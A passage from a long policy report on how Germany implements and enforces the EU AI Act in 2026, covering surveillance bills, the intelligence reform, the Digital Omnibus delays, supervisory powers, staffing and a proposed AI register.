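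Alexander Poitz, deputy chair of the police union GdP, defended the bills on other grounds. He said that they separate public data from protected private communication and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions. The 2025 drafts also excluded real-time matching. Sombetzki replied for AlgorithmWatch that the duties to delete data would achieve nothing in practice, and that people would have to assume their faces and voices were in a database. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, rejected the government's reliance on earlier constitutional rulings about video surveillance and number plate scanning. He was even more worried about the automated data analysis in the same package.

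Apart from the police representatives, almost all of the eight experts wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the powers entirely. At the time of the hearing, the two police bills were with the interior committee and the criminal procedure bill was with the legal affairs committee. The hearing is the last reported step, and no final vote had been reported by early December 2026.

### Saxony's police law

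Saxony's parliament passed a police law on 24 June 2026, without waiting for the federal bills. The vote was 60 to 53, with support from the CDU, the SPD and most members of the BSW, a party founded by Sahra Wagenknecht. *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen* (Pitz, 2026) lists the new powers. To avert dangers, the police may match faces and voices with internet data, run a data analysis platform, and use AI cameras that recognise faces, behaviour and dangerous objects and follow people from one camera to the next. They may also use covert number plate scanners and spyware that reads messages on a suspect's device.

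A judge must approve some of these measures. The governing parties needed the BSW's votes, and their deal with it weakened the bill in places, for example by dropping the plan to equip all officers with tasers. *CDU, SPD und BSW wollen Überwachung in Sachsen ausweiten* (Pitz, 2026) concludes that the deal softened the bill only a little and left opponents hardly any time.

The interior minister, Armin Schuster, said the law balanced security against civil rights and was in line with other states. Albrecht Pallas of the SPD argued that the police could no longer examine the growing amount of digital data by hand, and that Saxony would have the most detailed rules on police AI of any state. Leipzig nimmt Platz, an anti-fascist alliance, warned that the police had bypassed judicial approval before. Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club feared what a future government might do with the tools.

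Pitz presents this as a dispute about civil liberties, not about the AI Act, although the Act directly affects two of the powers. Live face recognition is allowed only under the exceptions in Article 5 and needs approval for each use, and the internet search raises the same database problem as the federal bills. A state parliament cannot remove either limit.

### AI in migration administration

In late July 2026 the federal government agreed on a bill for AI in asylum and residence procedures. *„Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben“* (Biselli, 2026) describes three new powers. Authorities could train and test AI systems on applicants' personal data. They could automatically monitor their own procedures, for instance to see whether they reject people with similar characteristics unusually often. And if the BAMF or a local immigration office doubted an applicant's statements, it could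 automatically check them against the internet.

Unlike the first known draft, the government's version explicitly excludes biometric data from these internet checks. That safeguard is limited, because the separate security package would let the BAMF search the internet by face. An applicant without a passport could therefore still be subject to a biometric search under that package.

The bill also obliges authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms. According to Biselli, Ferda Ataman, the federal anti-discrimination commissioner, found this insufficient during the government's internal consultations and asked for annual transparency reports. Such reports would be more important because entries for migration systems in the EU database are not public. Pro Asyl, a refugee rights organisation, called the bill a blank cheque and wanted parliament to abandon or fundamentally revise it. The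 federal data protection commissioner's office supported the aim of greater efficiency but wanted authorities to use anonymised data wherever that is enough. It also wanted a person to check whether there are concrete doubts before any internet search begins, not only to review the result. Natalie Pawlik, the integration commissioner, welcomed the bill because AI could ease bottlenecks and shorten the wait for a decision.

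The article's objections concern discrimination, data protection and the constitution, and are not based on the AI Act. The Bundestag was due to take up the bill after its summer break.

### The intelligence service reform

On 12 August 2026 the cabinet approved a reform package of about 700 pages for the foreign intelligence service (BND) and the domestic one (the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution). Biselli (2026) wrote in *Die Woche, in der die Regierung ihre Geheimdienstreform beschloss* that the government had largely ignored comments from data protection experts and civil society. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) published the coalition's amendments on 10 November in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*. The amendments allowed the domestic service to target organised crime and left the BND able to enter private homes in Germany and monitor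 journalists.

The Bundestag passed the reform three days later by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, nearly all from the Greens (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). The official aims were to strengthen the services' ability to gather intelligence and to implement requirements of the Constitutional Court. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) summarised the new powers as secretly entering homes, blocking data streams and disabling servers.

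Köver (2026), in *Die Woche, in der wir Richtung Geheimpolizei gehen*, writes that Germany is on its way to creating a kind of secret police. She objects that agents could enter a home and destroy or alter data without the resident ever finding out, and that they hardly have to account for it. She does not say the reform breaches the AI Act. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, focus on the reform's AI powers. They argue that lawmakers used a sense of urgency to avoid established standards for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the two services are under different controls, since they think the domestic one deserves stricter oversight.

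The AI Act offers little protection here, since Article 2(3) exempts what the intelligence services do exclusively for national security. The amendment on organised crime may have narrowed that exemption. The EU Court of Justice does not treat even serious crime as a matter of national security, so an AI system that the domestic service used against both spies and drug gangs would probably come under the AI Act.

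## Delays, softer rules and the capacity to enforce them

Germany got its AI supervisor on 29 July 2026, two days after the Digital Omnibus postponed the largest part of that supervisor's work. netzpolitik.org had reported the Omnibus deal on 7 May, hours after it was reached by negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026) described later deadlines and lighter duties for industry, and a new ban on apps that make sexualised deepfakes.

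### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, education, migration and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require companies to have a person oversee software that sorts job applications, although data protection law already limits fully automated decisions.

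Manufacturers are also now partly exempt from the AI Act if the safety law for their product contains comparable rules on AI. According to the law firm Linklaters in *Omnibus Agreement*, providers of AI-powered machinery are explicitly exempt from certain high-risk duties. For example, a robotic lawnmower might use AI to stop its blades when a child comes near. Its maker still has to show under machinery law that the mower is safe, but no longer has to meet all of the AI Act's requirements.

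The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to this exemption. According to Glismann and Köver, it warned that machines would no longer fall under AI supervision and that people could get hurt when they fail. The deal apparently also lets the Commission exempt further AI systems later without a new legislative procedure, which BEUC regards as a back door to deregulation. The warning about machines is somewhat too strong for Germany, where the inspectors who enforce machinery law can ask the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur for help with difficult AI questions. BEUC's objection to the Commission's new power is more convincing, because that power would allow more exemptions with less public debate.

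The new ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexual acts without consent. It became a priority after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made millions of non-consensual deepfakes within days in early 2026. A planned German law on digital violence would punish the people who spread such images, while the EU ban targets the companies that offer the tools. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance feared that the word "identifiable" would create loopholes. A provider might argue that nobody could recognise the person in the picture. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and is the first of the AI Act's prohibitions to take effect with a German supervisor already in place.

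Smaller changes loosened some rules and tightened others. Providers must still register a system in the EU database when they claim that it is exempt from the high-risk rules, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*. Developers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office will help oversee systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. The Bundesnetzagentur would therefore have help with a case like Grok.

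### Germany's part in the negotiations

Germany had tried to soften the AI Act before it became law. In November 2023, the Scholz government joined France and Italy in proposing codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, for the large models behind chatbots. The final regulation still imposed binding duties on the providers of those models.

The first round of talks began on 28 April 2026 and broke up after twelve hours, as Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Parliament and Council could not agree on how the AI Act should treat products that other EU laws already regulate. The main sticking point was machinery and medical devices, both important German industries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The newsletter also reported that Merz had diverged from his coalition partner. heise's *Blockade in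 Brussels* lists the ban on undressing apps as another point of contention.

In early November 2026, more than three months after the Omnibus took effect, digital minister Wildberger demanded further deregulation, including of the AI Act, at the government's digital summit in Berlin, as Menhard (2026) reported in *KI-Torschlusspanik* ("AI panic before the doors close").

netzpolitik.org also followed Germany's role in a related package, the data omnibus, which would loosen EU data protection law and is still under negotiation. Its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* lists a report by Dachwitz from June 2026 that Germany and Google wanted to save cookie banners. The proposal to get rid of the banners was, in his account, the only one in the package that was not primarily meant to make life easier for companies. In October Tomas Rudl reported that the member states had agreed on their position,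 and summed it up as more AI training and less data protection.

### The case for more time

The practical argument for the delay was that harmonised European technical standards were late. Following such a standard is the easiest way for a company to show that a high-risk system is lawful, because the AI Act then presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, a provider of hiring software knew that its training data had to be sufficiently representative, but had no agreed method for checking this.

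When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it cited the missing standards and the member states that had not yet named their authorities. Germany was one of those states, so its delay was part of the case for postponing the rules.

Manufacturers complained about duplication. A maker of medical devices already has to document risks and pass an assessment under medical device law, and would have had to repeat much of this under the AI Act. Businesses and policymakers also argued that the Act made European companies less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. German industry did not object to supervision itself, and in Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, a member of the association's management, called the KI-MIG good news because companies would finally know which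 authority was responsible for what.

The missing standards are a good reason for a delay, but not for permanent exemptions. Duplication justifies an exemption only where the other law requires the same thing. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, and no later than the current dates. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but this means the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, and no earlier if they are ready sooner.

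### Bans without a supervisor

For almost eighteen months, the AI Act's first prohibitions had no German supervisor. The clearest criticism of this gap comes from AlgorithmWatch, not netzpolitik.org. Sombetzki (2025) wrote in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* that the bans lacked the structure they needed to be effective, such as a way to receive complaints.

The bans still had some legal force. An employee could in principle have gone to court against an employer who used AI to read emotions, and a works council could have cited the ban in negotiations. But they would first have had to find out that the software existed and then prove how it worked, with no authority able to demand the documentation.

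Since 29 July 2026 the supervisors can act against any banned system that is still in use. It is doubtful whether they can also impose fines for use that ended before that date. German law allows a penalty only if a law already provided for it when the conduct occurred, and a company would argue that the AI Act's fines could not take effect in Germany until the KI-MIG was in force.

### Orders and fines

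If an employee complains to the Bundesnetzagentur that a call centre uses software to read the staff's emotions from their voices, the agency can demand the technical documentation, enter the offices during business hours without notice, and buy a copy of the software under a false name to find out how it works. These powers come from the EU's general market surveillance law, which legislators wrote mainly for physical goods. The act in the Bundesgesetzblatt adapts them to software by letting authorities inspect and test systems remotely, through programming interfaces, and bring in outside technicians. If the complaint is justified, the agency can order the call centre to stop, and can restrict the sale of the software or have it withdrawn from the market.

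The AI Act reserves its highest fines for prohibited practices like this one. A company that breaks the transparency rules, for example by hiding that a chatbot is a machine, can be fined up to 15 million euros or three per cent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum for giving an authority false information is 7.5 million euros or one per cent of turnover. The KI-MIG sets aside a general German rule under which a company can be fined only if one of its managers committed an offence. An authority can therefore fine the call centre without proving who decided to switch on the software.

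A company can still delay an order by filing an objection or a lawsuit. Under general German administrative law, this usually suspends the order until the case is decided, unless the authority demands immediate compliance and justifies it. The KI-MIG removes this suspension for BaFin's orders and for certain radio equipment and medical devices, but not for the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary cases.

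Public authorities have much less to fear. If a ministry used the same emotion software on its staff, it could receive an order but no fine. The act also puts several obstacles in the way of an order:

- The supervisor must first inform the body that oversees the authority and give it time to comment. It can skip this step in urgent cases, but never when the authority is a law enforcement body.
- If a federal tax authority breaks the rules when it uses AI to administer taxes, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If they cannot agree by a deadline, the finance ministry takes over the case, and so supervises its own administration.
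- Supervisors generally may not collect data that would expose confidential sources or classified information, although they can do so in individual cases if their task requires it.

The final act kept the chamber for police, migration and justice, whose members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. The chamber can examine a face recognition system, but it may not review whether an individual use of live face recognition met the AI Act's conditions, or whether the police had the necessary approval to search stored footage. Those decisions are left to whoever approved the use and to the courts. The chamber also does not supervise state police forces, because each state decides who supervises its own public bodies.

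### Posts and money

In its March 2026 bill, the federal government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 posts for its new AI tasks and 9.8 for general administration. The total of 43 is a tenth of the 430 posts at the federal data protection commissioner's office. The government put the agency's annual costs at about 6.2 million euros for staff, equipment and overheads, plus 6.3 million for IT, the regulatory sandbox and a connection to the EU database. It also planned 13 posts at the Federal Office for Information Security, eight at ZITiS (which develops technology for the security authorities) and five at the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. States and municipalities would bear 33 million of the 49 million euros in total annual costs to public administration.

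The bill did not fund any of these posts and left the details to the budgets of the coming years. Sombetzki had complained in October 2025 that the draft did not break down the money for supervision, so associations could not judge whether it was enough.

In *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("Supervision without supervisors"), published in Tagesspiegel Background on 26 August, Moraht (2026) reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. She called the gap between the posts and the calculated need "huge". The agency had become the main supervisor for the EU's Digital Services Act in 2024 and for the AI Act and the Data Act in 2026, and a law on political advertising was about to follow. Moraht's finding covers all of these laws, so it cannot be used to work out how many of the 43 AI posts have funding. But without new posts, the agency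 would have to move people from other work or supervise AI with fewer staff than the government considered necessary.

This evidence of understaffing comes from outside netzpolitik.org, which looked at a different part of the budget. Menhard (2026) wrote in November, in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, that it remained unclear how much the federal government spends on AI and how Wildberger intends to pay for his plans.

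A provider that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit a plan to the supervisory authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the law treats the test as approved, so an understaffed authority could approve a risky test without reviewing it.

The Omnibus gives the Bundesnetzagentur time to hire, because until December 2027 the agency mainly has to enforce the bans and the transparency rules. That is still a lot of work. Since August 2026, AI-generated content has had to be recognisable to both people and machines, for example through watermarks, as Bergt (2026) explained in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*.

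The chamber must give the Bundestag the first official account of enforcement by 31 March 2027, in a report on its work in 2026 that will cover only the sensitive uses. The government's broader evaluation of the supervisory structure is due by about the end of January 2028, eight weeks after the first high-risk duties begin, which is too early to show whether the authorities can enforce those duties.

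### The digital summit and the missing register

netzpolitik.org's coverage of the digital summit shows how the site judges the government's AI policy as a whole. In a commentary, Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* ("To the beat of business"), wrote that the government had wasted the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI, and had talked about growth and the use of data once again. Menhard reported that the organisers had moved critics from civil society to side events or had not invited them at all. Wildberger called for fewer doubters and warned against overrating the risks.

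Both articles assess the summit by what was missing from it, which fits the site's declared stance. The government would probably reply that Merz spoke of an epochal shift in power that politics must respond to prudently and in line with its values, and that its new AI task force covers AI safety and the effects on society. But Menhard reports that one of the task force's goals is to have more than 80 per cent of the population actively using AI, which gives reason to doubt how critical of AI that work will be.

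The government also wants to use far more AI itself. By 2030, more than 90 per cent of federal authorities are to use at least one AI application for their core tasks or to relieve their central departments. Some already use AI to check whether applications are complete or to summarise long documents. The digital ministry is also promoting AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. In *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, Menhard (2026) objected that these agents are opaque and make too many errors. She argued that the underlying problem, which the ministry was avoiding, is that authorities keep their knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data.

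Much of this will never appear in the EU database, which covers high-risk systems and is unlikely to include a program that summarises documents. AlgorithmWatch proposes a mandatory national register that would cover such programs too. Sombetzki proposed that each entry state what problem a system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands already has a national register. The BMDS runs a voluntary "marketplace of AI possibilities" where authorities can present their systems to one another, but Sombetzki argued that voluntary entries would inevitably leave gaps.

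A register would mean extra paperwork, although Sombetzki expects it to save money by showing authorities what others have already built. It would also be incomplete, because the federation cannot currently create a joint register with the states. In March 2026 Sombetzki told the Bundestag that the bill still did not provide for a register, and the final act does not include one among the Bundesnetzagentur's tasks. Its absence also affects enforcement, because people can rarely tell when AI has played a part in an official decision about them, and those who cannot tell have no reason to complain to the Bundesnetzagentur.
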